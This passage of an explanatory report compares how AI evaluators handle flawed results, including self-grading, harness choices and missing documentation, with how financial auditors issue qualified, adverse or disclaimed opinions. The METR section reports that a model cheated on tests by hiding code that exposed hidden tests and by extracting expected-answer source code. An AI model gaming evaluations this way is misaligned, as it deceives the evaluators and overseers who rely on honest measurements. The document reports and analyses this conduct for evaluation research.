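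The EU code implicitly goes further than any of these. An evaluation whose outcome depends on the judge's bias doesn't meet the code's requirement to demonstrate internal validity, so a developer shouldn't rely on it. But nearly every judge has some bias, and the requirement doesn't specify how much is acceptable. A developer and a regulator could both accept the requirement and still disagree about whether a 6-point bias breaches it.

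## How have AI evaluators published results they knew to be flawed?

Evaluators who know of a flaw mostly have to decide for themselves what to do with the result, and several did so publicly in 2026. In two of the cases below, a company's model graded its own work, so self-preference may have affected the figures. The other cases involve defects other than judge bias, such as a model that cheated or a survey that was too small, but the evaluators faced the same choice between correcting, qualifying, flagging and rejecting a result.

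### Claude rates its own share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude now does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where no human takes part. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or AL4.

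Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, and notes in its post that its own models made the ratings. Claude was therefore rating its own work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work while discussing the problems other labs would face in publishing similar figures. Readers could easily take a warning in that context as a general remark about method rather than a caveat about the 26% figure.

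Neither newspaper reports an estimate of how much Claude's ratings differ from a person's. Anthropic published the 26% figure and named the risk, so the figure is closest to a flagged result.

Claude put less than 1% of February's work at AL4, so it can't have wrongly promoted more than about 1% of the work below that level. If its error rates were the same in August, the correction formula gives a rough lower bound of (26 − 1) / (100 − 1), or about 25%, for that month's true AL4 share. Self-preference would then explain almost none of the rise.

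But the error rates may well have changed. A judge is most likely to promote work that falls just short of AL4, and there was presumably much less of that in February. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 pieces of work in August, 16 really reached AL4 and 75 reached AL3, and that Claude promoted 10 of the 75 to AL4. The index would be 26% instead of the correct 16%. If the same judge had made almost no mistakes in February, the index would greatly overstate a real rise.

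AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely a person directed the work, which Slack messages may not record. Anthropic could check Claude's ratings by asking the people who supervised a random sample of the work to rate it as well. They might be biased too, for instance if they like to think they were in charge, but a large disagreement with Claude would at least show that the 26% needs a wider margin.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and METR's researchers disagreed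 on some points. The estimate makes it more plausible that Claude does a growing share of the work, but it can't confirm the 26% figure, because a company's speed and the share of work its AI leads are different quantities.

### Claude rates its own success

Anthropic had already used a similar arrangement in a January report on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). It had Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025, including how complex the tasks were, how much freedom the users gave Claude, and how successful Claude was. Anthropic tells readers in the first paragraph of the introduction, before presenting any results, that the measures come from asking Claude.

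That is a better place for the notice than a discussion of what other labs might do, but readers still can't tell from it which results they can trust. Claude probably misses more of its mistakes on tasks it finds hard, where it also makes more of them, which would distort comparisons between tasks. Those comparisons would be sound if Claude were equally generous on every kind of task.

In an invented example, Claude succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. When it grades the conversations, it recognises every success but notices only 80% of the failures on easy tasks and 40% of those on hard tasks.

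| | True success rate | Failures that Claude misses | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 2 of 10 | 92% |
| Hard tasks | 60% | 24 of 40 | 84% |

The gap between easy and hard tasks shrinks from 30 points to 8. A reader who knew that Claude did the grading might expect both rates to be somewhat high, but would have no reason to expect the gap to shrink so much. The evaluator would need to have people grade some conversations from both easy and hard tasks and publish the rate of missed failures for each group.

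### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

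METR published three estimates, which differ only in how they treat the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, a model might attempt ten tasks that each take a person about 20 hours, solve three honestly, fail three honestly and cheat on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its estimated time horizon could therefore be below, at or above 20 hours, depending on the rule.

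This isn't judge bias, because even with a perfect grader, human or AI, METR would still have to decide what a run with cheating shows about the model's ability. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. If METR caught every cheat, the horizon for honest work should lie between 11.3 and 270-odd hours, apart from random error. But all three rules count a cheat that METR missed as a success, so even 11.3 hours may be too high.

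Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate for the same model.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It therefore rejected them for their main purpose but still published them. Readers can see that the standard rule gives an unremarkable time horizon and that this result depends heavily on the rule. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, with its interval of 5 to 40 hours, it would have followed its usual method but misled nearly everyone about how much it knew.

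METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Rejecting the time horizon therefore made METR rely more on the company it was evaluating.

METR also disclosed at the top of the post that its independence was limited, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. Even so, METR comes close to qualifying the result. It tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

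### Single numbers and lower limits

METR's warning affected the coverage of Sol. Transformer put the problem in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The article also used the standard estimate to place Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Using the estimate this way is hard to avoid when readers want to know how a new model compares with others.

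METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, twice the figure for the previous leader, but the estimate was very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Readers of METR's web page could find this range by moving the cursor over the model's dot on the chart. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had too few harder ones left to establish an upper limit. METR's staff warned people on Twitter not to take the number too literally, but some people who see the chart will not see that warning, and copies of the chart will not include it.

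Much of this uncertainty was random noise, not judge bias, so more tasks of the right difficulty would have reduced it. The evaluators would still have had to decide how to count Sol's cheating.

METR reported a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least" 16 hours, and said this was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. Anthropic included both the lower limit and this caveat when it cited the result in *When AI builds itself*. The words "at least" are short enough to be repeated with the number, while an interval on a web page can easily get lost. But a lower limit works only when the evaluator knows whether the measurement is too high or too low. METR couldn't use one for Sol because it couldn't be sure it had found all the cheating.

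### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all the games. A model plays through a harness, software that connects it to the game and controls what it can see and remember. In September 2026, the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and described them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

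In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for its models. These are the scores at four of the six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
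| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each harness, at different levels of effort. ARC Prize said to use the Standard harness for comparisons between companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model can do with the help its developer designed for it. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, so ARC Prize had no reason to adjust either.

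The mistake arose when people compared scores from different harnesses. The most widely repeated comparison was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The article also acknowledges that The Next Web's launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra led Sol by 55 points, not 92.

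OpenAI had objected to the original harness before Astra's scores appeared. In July, it showed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that Sol had solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's own harness, like the later Provider Adapter, kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. If the scores also tripled on ARC Prize's private test games, Sol would reach about 23%, and Astra's lead with the extra help would be about 77 points.

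OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its objection was reasonable. A shared harness can favor some models over others, just as a shared judge can. If one company's models depend more on their hidden reasoning than another's, removing it between requests lowers their scores more. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, and it replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under the Standard conditions. Whether the missing memory is a defect or part of the test therefore depends on what one wants to measure.

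ARC Prize decided to publish results from both harnesses in future, with a label on each. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain the difference. ARC Prize kept Astra's Standard score alongside the higher score from the new harness, and The Next Web still gave Sol's Standard score as 7.8%. Standard scores from before Astra can therefore still be compared with new ones.

Even the evaluator who introduced a label can omit it. In the summary of its Astra article, ARC Prize says that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The summary names the harness for the two scores but not for this figure, which the article later explains comes from the Provider Adapter. A reader of the summary could combine the 96% with the 62.7% and conclude that Astra beat people on efficiency under the Standard conditions, a result ARC Prize doesn't report.

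ARC Prize was more careful with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. It described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and pointed out that its human testers did not have these tools.

### When a reviewer finds the flaw

Anthropic, METR and ARC Prize each announced the problems above themselves. In another case, an outside reviewer objected after publication. METR (2026) reviewed the section on the dangers of AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

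One of METR's main objections was to a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had problems with its sample size, the level of detail in its questions, and the way it presented them. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR therefore thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR also objected that Anthropic had not properly considered that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it completely, which METR thought could also be dangerous. A larger and better survey would not fix that. Similarly, removing a judge's bias doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

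METR judged whether the survey's evidence was strong enough for the claim, without replacing the survey's figures with its own. An evaluator can do this without knowing the correct number. For Alder and Birch, a reviewer who found that Alder's own model had done the grading could say that a 4-point lead over an even split was too small to support the claim that Alder is better. The reviewer would need a reason to think a bias of that size was likely, but not a validation sample.

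METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains the main differences between the reviews. In the updated review, METR still objects to the survey and the gap in the argument, so readers can tell that the expected changes did not resolve either problem. METR also states that both the report and its review apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview.

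Having both versions matters because people may already have relied on the earlier one. If Anthropic changed the report and METR described only the new text, someone who read the original in March would struggle to know which of its claims had been in doubt.

### How often readers lack the basic details

Most published scores come with much less explanation than these. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked how much information accompanied them. The results came from 30 organisations, some reporting on their own models and others on someone else's.

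They first looked for the settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, they required only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, they also wanted details such as the harness and the limits on each run.

Grouping the results by model, benchmark and type of score gave 50,461 combinations, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent test lacked both the evaluation's plan and its limits.

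The researchers had reports from both the developer and an independent evaluator for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

The researchers also checked each benchmark against a list of 28 items, such as its purpose, scoring method and known limitations. The median benchmark had about three of them (10.7%).

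These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. Reuel and colleagues took the data from shared databases, leaderboards and contributions from other researchers, so a setting that an evaluator gave only in a PDF may count as missing. Their main source of benchmark descriptions had matching records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark was therefore probably one of the 424 without a record, and its low score may partly reflect gaps in the database. One of the 28 items, whether a benchmark is still in active use, depends on developers volunteering the information to the new system, and none had yet done so.

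Even so, a setting that appears only in a PDF is little help to someone comparing fifty models on a leaderboard. The missing details also make it hard to tell why scores differ. Of 181 groups in which different organisations reported the same measure for the same model, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random error. Others may come from different prompts, harnesses or graders.

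Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. For the rest, a reader who suspects a score is flawed has no other party's score to compare it with.

The 96.5% figure also doesn't measure how often evaluators conceal a biased judge. The basic settings don't include the judge's identity, so a score from an unnamed AI judge could pass that check. The researchers' more detailed view for technical readers does include the judge's settings. They also record whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, which every policy specialist they interviewed considered important. But like the AAIMES Network's rule on conflicts of interest, that record leaves out the judge's own ties to the developer.

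Reuel and colleagues' website shows readers what information is missing, but they don't correct or reject any scores, and they set no pass mark. A policy official might see a plain sentence saying that the evaluator did not document how they prompted the model, while a researcher would see the names of the missing settings. When scores differ, the site can also list known differences in set-up.

Software adds these marks, so flagging results on this very large scale takes evaluators no effort. But a mark on 96.5% of results can't help a reader choose between them. A mark for "judge related to a system under test" would presumably apply to far fewer results and be more informative about each one, though software can add it only if the evaluator has recorded which model did the grading.

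## How do financial auditors qualify an opinion?

Anthropic, METR and ARC Prize each had to decide for themselves how to handle a flawed result. Auditors of company accounts face a similar decision every year, but professional standards specify which kind of opinion to give, what heading to put above it and how to describe the defect.

### Who writes the accounts and who gives the opinion

A company's managers write its accounts. They record what the company earned and what it owes, and they estimate amounts nobody can know exactly, such as how many customers will never pay. The auditor, an outside accountant, checks the accounts against evidence, usually by testing samples, and gives an opinion on them. Shareholders and lenders can read the opinion alongside the accounts.

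A company's managers remain responsible for its accounts even if an accountant helped to prepare them. *AS 3320*, an auditing standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes the accounts as "representations of management". An auditor who finds an error therefore has to ask the managers to correct it. If they refuse, the auditor can only change the opinion. An AI evaluator, who usually produces the result as well as vouching for it, can correct it without anyone's consent.

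An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material error gives an unmodified opinion, which American standards call "unqualified". It states that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", so they may still contain small errors. All other opinions are called modified.

### Two causes and two degrees

International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) sets the rules for modified opinions, and many countries publish their own editions. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from the Irish audit supervisor, applies to financial periods that start on or after 15 December 2026, although auditors may adopt it earlier. It has the same basic scheme as the older New Zealand edition, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 705 (Revised)* (2015).

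The auditor has to decide whether the accounts contain a material error or whether there was too little evidence to tell. The auditor also has to judge whether the effect, or possible effect, is pervasive. The answers determine the opinion, as the table shows with four invented companies:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion: Marlow Furniture values its unsold chairs too high | Adverse opinion: Tarn Holdings leaves its largest business out of the accounts |
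| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: nobody independent saw Pell Toys count its stock | Disclaimer of opinion: a fire destroyed most of Cobb Haulage's records |

Marlow's chairs cost £5.0 million to make but would now bring in only £4.2 million. Accounting rules require Marlow to value this stock at the lower figure, but the managers used the higher one. The auditor knows the size of the error and has found nothing else wrong, and so approves the accounts except for the value of the stock.

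Tarn's accounts leave out a hotel chain it owns, which makes most of the group's sales. The figures for sales, wages, debts and profit are therefore all wrong, and the auditor states that the accounts do not give a fair picture. The auditor may not know the right figures. In IAASA's example of an adverse opinion, a company also left out a subsidiary, and working out the effect was not practicable.

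Pell appointed its auditor in February, after the December stock count, so the auditor can't confirm the stock figure, though it may be correct. Cobb's auditor can confirm very little, so it gives no opinion. This is called a disclaimer, and it doesn't mean the auditor found the accounts to be wrong.

The Australian edition of the standard, published by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), includes missed stock counts and destroyed records among its examples of missing evidence. But an auditor who misses one check may still find the evidence another way. If Pell's auditor can count the toys in February and use delivery and sales records to work back to the December stock level, the opinion needs no qualification.

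The rules are stricter if the managers cause the problem, for instance by keeping the auditor out of the warehouse. The auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor must tell the people who oversee them, usually the board, and look for other evidence. If there is none and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign from the audit if that is feasible and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The auditor may also have to reconsider the risk of fraud.

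In extremely rare cases, an auditor has enough evidence about each uncertainty facing a company but must still disclaim an opinion because the uncertainties could interact. For example, the company might face several lawsuits while negotiating a loan that depends on their outcome. The auditor may understand each lawsuit and the loan separately and still be unable to form an opinion on the accounts.

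### When an effect is pervasive

Under ISA 705, an effect is pervasive if the auditor judges that it meets any of these descriptions:

- It is not confined to particular items in the accounts. Tarn's missing hotels affect almost every line.
- It is confined to particular items, but they make up, or could make up, a substantial proportion of the accounts. This would be true of a company whose only large asset is a stake in a foreign mine that the auditor can't value.
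- It concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. A company might report all its figures correctly but fail to mention that it has lost its licence to operate.

The standard gives no percentage for a "substantial proportion", so two competent auditors could disagree about a borderline case. Managers have a reason to argue for the milder opinion.

An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole cannot approve one part of them in the same report under the same accounting rules. For example, Tarn's auditor can't add that the cash balance is correct, because that would contradict the overall opinion. This rule prevents a company from advertising the one figure its auditor approved.

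An auditor can give separate opinions on the year's results and on the company's position at year-end. For example, a new auditor may have watched the year-end stock count but have no evidence about the opening stock. The cost of goods sold is the opening stock plus purchases minus the closing stock, so an error in the opening stock makes the year's profit wrong. It doesn't affect the closing stock, which the auditor saw. If the possible error is large enough, the auditor can disclaim an opinion on the year's results and give a clean opinion on the closing balance sheet.

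### What the auditor's report must contain

Auditors must change the heading above the opinion to "Qualified Opinion", "Adverse Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion", so readers can tell that something is wrong before reading the opinion. A qualified opinion uses the words "except for the effects of" the defect, or "except for the possible effects of" if the problem is missing evidence. Auditors may not write "subject to" instead, a phrase IAASA considers not clear or forceful enough.

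The next section, headed "Basis for Qualified Opinion", explains the defect. If an error concerns specific amounts, the auditor must give its financial effects in figures unless that is impracticable, and must say so if it is. Suppose Marlow reported a profit of £4.0 million before tax and £3.0 million after tax at 25%. A shortened version of its auditor's report might read:

> **Qualified Opinion**
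>
> In our opinion, except for the effects of the overvalued stock described below, the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances.
>
> **Basis for Qualified Opinion**
>
> The company values its stock at its cost of £5.0 million. Accounting standards require the lower figure of £4.2 million. Using that figure would raise the cost of sales by £0.8 million, reduce tax by £0.2 million, and reduce both profit after tax and shareholders' equity by £0.6 million.

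A reader can use these figures to correct Marlow's profit after tax from £3.0 million to £2.4 million. Pell's auditor can't provide such figures, because nobody knows whether the stock figure is wrong. The report on Pell must instead explain why the auditor couldn't get the evidence.

When managers leave out information that the rules require, the auditor describes what is missing. The auditor must also supply the information if the law allows it, the evidence is sufficient and doing so is practicable. It isn't practicable if the managers never prepared the information or if it would be far too long for the report.

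An auditor who gives an adverse opinion must still describe smaller problems if they are material. If Tarn had also overvalued its stock by a material amount, the auditor would have to describe that too, since a reader might still use the stock figure.

Audit reports on listed companies normally include a section on key audit matters, the issues that needed most attention in the audit. When the auditor disclaims an opinion, the standard forbids this section unless the law requires it, because a detailed account of work on other issues could make those parts of the accounts seem more trustworthy than they are. Irish law requires the section for some companies, including listed ones. In a disclaimer, the auditor also writes that the company engaged them to audit the accounts, not that they audited them.

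Before issuing a modified opinion, the auditor shows the proposed wording to the people who oversee the company. They can dispute the facts or provide more evidence, and they learn of the problem before the shareholders do.

### Drawing attention without modifying the opinion

Under a separate standard, ISA 706, an auditor can add an emphasis-of-matter paragraph to point readers to information that the accounts already present properly and that the auditor considers fundamental to understanding them. The paragraph also states that the opinion is not modified because of this information.

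Suppose Marlow corrects its stock figure but faces a £10 million lawsuit over a chair that collapsed. Nobody knows who will win. If the managers explain the lawsuit fully in the accounts, the auditor can give an ordinary opinion and add an emphasis paragraph directing readers to the explanation. If the managers leave out the lawsuit, the accounts contain a material error, and the auditor has to give a qualified or adverse opinion, even if an emphasis paragraph mentions the lawsuit.

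The distinction depends on what is uncertain. The outcome of the lawsuit is uncertain because it lies in the future, and the accounts describe that uncertainty correctly. The stock figure for Pell's toys was either right or wrong on the day of the count, but the auditor couldn't find out which.

Auditors also need not modify their opinion when they doubt that a company can stay in business. The *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that American auditors must express this with the words "substantial doubt" and may not make the conclusion conditional, for instance by writing that there will be substantial doubt if the company fails to find a lender. The company must disclose its difficulties prominently and describe a workable plan to survive for at least 12 months from the date of the accounts.

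### How large an error has to be

Only material errors affect the opinion. An error is material if a reasonable person would be likely to think it mattered. Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error below 5% isn't material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances.

In the bulletin's example, a company has overstated its net income by 4% and its earnings per share by two cents. Its managers and auditor conclude that the overstatement is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC's staff reply that the managers and auditor may not assume this from the percentage alone.

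A smaller error can matter too. Suppose that a company reports a profit of $5.1 million when the correct figure is $5.0 million, an error of 2%. Any of these invented facts could make it material:

| Fact | Effect of the error |
|---|---|
| Last year's profit was $5.05 million | A fall in profit looks like a rise |
| Analysts expected $5.08 million | The company appears to have beaten expectations |
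| A loan agreement requires at least $5.05 million | The lender doesn't learn that the company broke the agreement |
| Managers get a bonus at $5.1 million | The company pays a bonus they didn't earn |

In each case, the correct and reported figures fall on opposite sides of a threshold that matters to someone, just as a small judge bias can reverse the order of two systems with close scores. The bulletin also lists errors that turn a loss into a profit, hide an illegal transaction or affect compliance with regulations. An error in a small division can be material if managers have told investors that the company's future depends on that division.

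Auditors also consider how precisely the item can be measured. A bank balance has an exact value, so a $100,000 error in one is harder to excuse than the same error in an estimate of future warranty claims.

Auditors have to consider each error separately before looking at the combined effect, because errors that cancel out can still mislead. If a company overstates both its sales and its expenses by $10 million, its profit is correct, but investors will think it sells more than it does.

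Small errors can also build up over several years. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $4 million sets aside $100,000 too little for repairs each year. This is only 2.5% of one year's profit, but after six years the reserve is $600,000 short. Correcting it all at once would remove 15% of that year's profit.

Managers are also not allowed to deliberately keep an error just below the threshold. The SEC's staff argue that managers who deliberately adjust a figure presumably think investors will care about it. A deliberate error can be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because companies have a separate duty to keep accurate books.

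The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a formal rule, but it has lasted well. Experts who discussed it with an SEC advisory committee in 2024 saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). Its weakness is that "a reasonable person" doesn't give an auditor a number, so the managers and the auditor can disagree in good faith about whether a 3% error is material. A fixed limit would settle the matter, but managers would then know exactly how large a misstatement the auditor would accept.

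### Where a qualification is not enough

If Marlow and Pell were American listed companies, the SEC would generally refuse the accounts of both. Under the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, accounts do not meet the audit requirement if the auditor qualified the opinion because of missing evidence, unacceptable accounting methods or incomplete disclosures.

The reasons differ. Pell's auditor couldn't do all the work an audit requires, so in the staff's view Pell has not had the audit that the rules demand. Marlow's auditor did all the work, but the SEC presumes that accounts breaking the accounting rules are inaccurate or misleading, even if a note or the auditor's report explains the problem. So Marlow's accounts would be unacceptable even though readers could correct the profit themselves in a few seconds.

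The SEC doesn't accept adverse opinions or disclaimers either. In all these cases, it treats the company's annual report as late, which can stop the company from using the shorter forms for selling new shares. The staff may make an exception in rare cases, but the company must ask before filing. The SEC accepts going-concern paragraphs as long as the auditor hasn't also qualified the opinion.

This seems at odds with the text of the US regulation. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the rule on auditors' reports still required auditors to state any exception clearly and to give its effect where practicable. An auditor can follow that rule fully and still produce a report that the staff won't accept, because disclosing a defect properly doesn't make the accounts acceptable.

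The strict rule gives managers a strong reason to fix errors before publication. Marlow's managers could value the chairs correctly in an afternoon to avoid having the annual report rejected. The rule is harsher on companies that can't fix the problem. If Pell's auditor finds no other way to check the stock, Pell faces the same consequences, even though its figures may be correct. A lender to a private company that doesn't file with the SEC can read the qualification and decide whether the uncertain stock matters to the loan.

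### Auditors who would be checking their own work

An auditor also has to be independent of the company. Under the US rules, reproduced in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, auditors must be independent both in fact and in appearance. The SEC first asks whether a relationship does any of four things:

- It gives the auditor and the company a mutual or conflicting interest.
- It makes the auditor check their own work.
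- It makes the auditor act as a manager or employee of the company.
- It makes the auditor an advocate for the company.

Accountants call the danger in the second case a self-review threat. Suppose the firm auditing Marlow had also valued Marlow's chairs. If the firm overlooked the fall in prices the first time, it could easily overlook it again for the same reason. If it did notice, it would have to admit its mistake to a client. A model that grades its own answers has at least the first problem.

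Under *AS 3320*, an accountant who is not independent must disclaim an opinion on the accounts, no matter how much work they did, and state that they are not independent. They cannot issue a qualified opinion instead. The standard's sample wording also includes a statement that the accountant did not audit the accounts.

Accountants who aren't independent are also not allowed to explain why or to describe the checks they carried out. The PCAOB thinks such details might confuse readers about how much the lack of independence matters. A reader who learned that the accountant owned only a few shares, or had spent 2,000 hours on the work, might decide to trust the figures anyway. The rule leaves readers unable to tell a minor conflict from a serious one, but the PCAOB evidently prefers that they treat both as disqualifying.

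Auditing rules treat a lack of independence differently from an ordinary error because it affects every judgment in the audit. If Marlow overvalues its chairs by £0.8 million, the auditor can name the figure and approve the rest. If the auditor is biased, no part of the accounts has had a reliable check, and the auditor's own estimate of the damage is no more reliable than the rest of the report. An auditor who feels capable of being fair still can't give an opinion if they are not independent under the rules.

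The company then needs another auditor, since the SEC doesn't accept a disclaimer. *AS 3320* is an old standard, as its sample dates of "19X1" suggest, but it was still on the PCAOB's list in January 2026. For ordinary opinions, the PCAOB's *AS 3101* also requires the auditor to state in the report that they must be independent of the company.

### When published accounts prove wrong

Sometimes a company discovers a serious error after investors have used the accounts. Correcting the accounts, which accountants call a restatement, can take months. US rules therefore require a warning before the corrected figures are ready.

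Suppose a listed company discovers that it recorded some of last year's sales too early. Once it concludes that investors should no longer rely on the published accounts, it has four business days to report this under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, the form for important news. The same item applies when the auditor warns the company that nobody should still rely on the audit report. According to SEC staff answers about the form (SEC, 2017), a company that has already reported the error doesn't need to file a second notice when the auditor reaches the same conclusion. It must file one if the auditor has found a different error.

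SEC staff regard the notice as an alert to the market. They say it must state specifically that investors can no longer rely on the accounts and which periods this affects, and they will ask for an amendment if it doesn't. The reasons should be as clear and specific as possible, even if the company doesn't know all the facts yet. Under guidance reproduced by PwC, the company has to file the notice on Form 8-K and can't just mention the problem in its next quarterly report.

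A mistake doesn't require one if it appears only in the computer-readable version of the accounts that companies also file. The company must correct that file promptly, but investors can continue to rely on the accounts themselves.

When the restated accounts appear, the auditor can give an unqualified opinion on them. The auditor's report should include a paragraph on the correction, so that readers who used the old figures know those figures have changed.

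Many corrections happen without a notice of this kind. Audit Analytics' *2018 Financial Restatements* (2019) distinguishes two types:

| Type | What the company does | Number or share in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reissuance | Warns investors not to rely on the old accounts, then reissues them | 119 restatements |
| Revision | Corrects the old figures in a regular report, with no earlier warning | 74.3% of all restatements |

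A revision is appropriate if the original error was too small to make the accounts unreliable. But the company decides this first, and it has a reason to prefer the less visible method. Chung and Cohen (2019), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that there are no clear guidelines for deciding this. This has raised concerns that companies hide serious errors in less visible reports, which they call stealth restatements. The 74.3% doesn't show how often that happens, because it also includes appropriate revisions.

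### How investors respond

Qualified opinions are hard to study among American listed companies because the SEC rarely accepts them. Notices that accounts are no longer reliable are much more common. *Stock Price Reactions to Item 4.02 Disclosures in SEC Form 8-K Filings*, an analysis by a company that sells data from SEC filings, covers more than 8,000 of these notices from 2004 to 2023. It reports that share prices fell relative to what one would otherwise expect, and that the losses grew over time.

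Investors therefore seem to notice when a company withdraws its accounts, but it is less clear what they are reacting to. If a company announces that it overstated its profit by 20% and its shares fall by 30%, investors may be allowing for the lower profit, but they may also have stopped trusting the managers or expect expensive lawsuits. The losses might grow because investors need time to understand the notice, or because more bad news arrives in the following weeks.

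Investors probably also react more strongly to these notices because each one arrives by itself, on a form for important news, and withdraws figures they had already accepted. A qualified opinion arrives with the annual accounts, so any change in the share price could be a response to the results. The size of the reaction to one therefore can't be used to predict the reaction to the other.

Another problem for a study of modified opinions is that many of the companies were probably already in trouble. If investors know that a company is running out of money, its share price may have fallen long before the auditor expresses any doubt. A small reaction on the day of the report would then show that the opinion contained little news, not that investors ignored it. A large reaction could mean that the auditor told investors something new, or that they expected lenders to respond by demanding repayment.

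In their bulletin, the SEC's staff say that managers who expect an error to move the share price significantly should take this into account when deciding whether the error is material. But they also warn that the market's reaction is too blunt a measure to settle the question by itself.

Even a large fall in the share price doesn't show that investors adjusted by the right amount. To test that, a researcher needs to know the correct value. This is easier in an experiment, such as those on disclosed conflicts of interest, than in a stock market.

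## How do laboratories and statistical agencies mark results they know to be biased?

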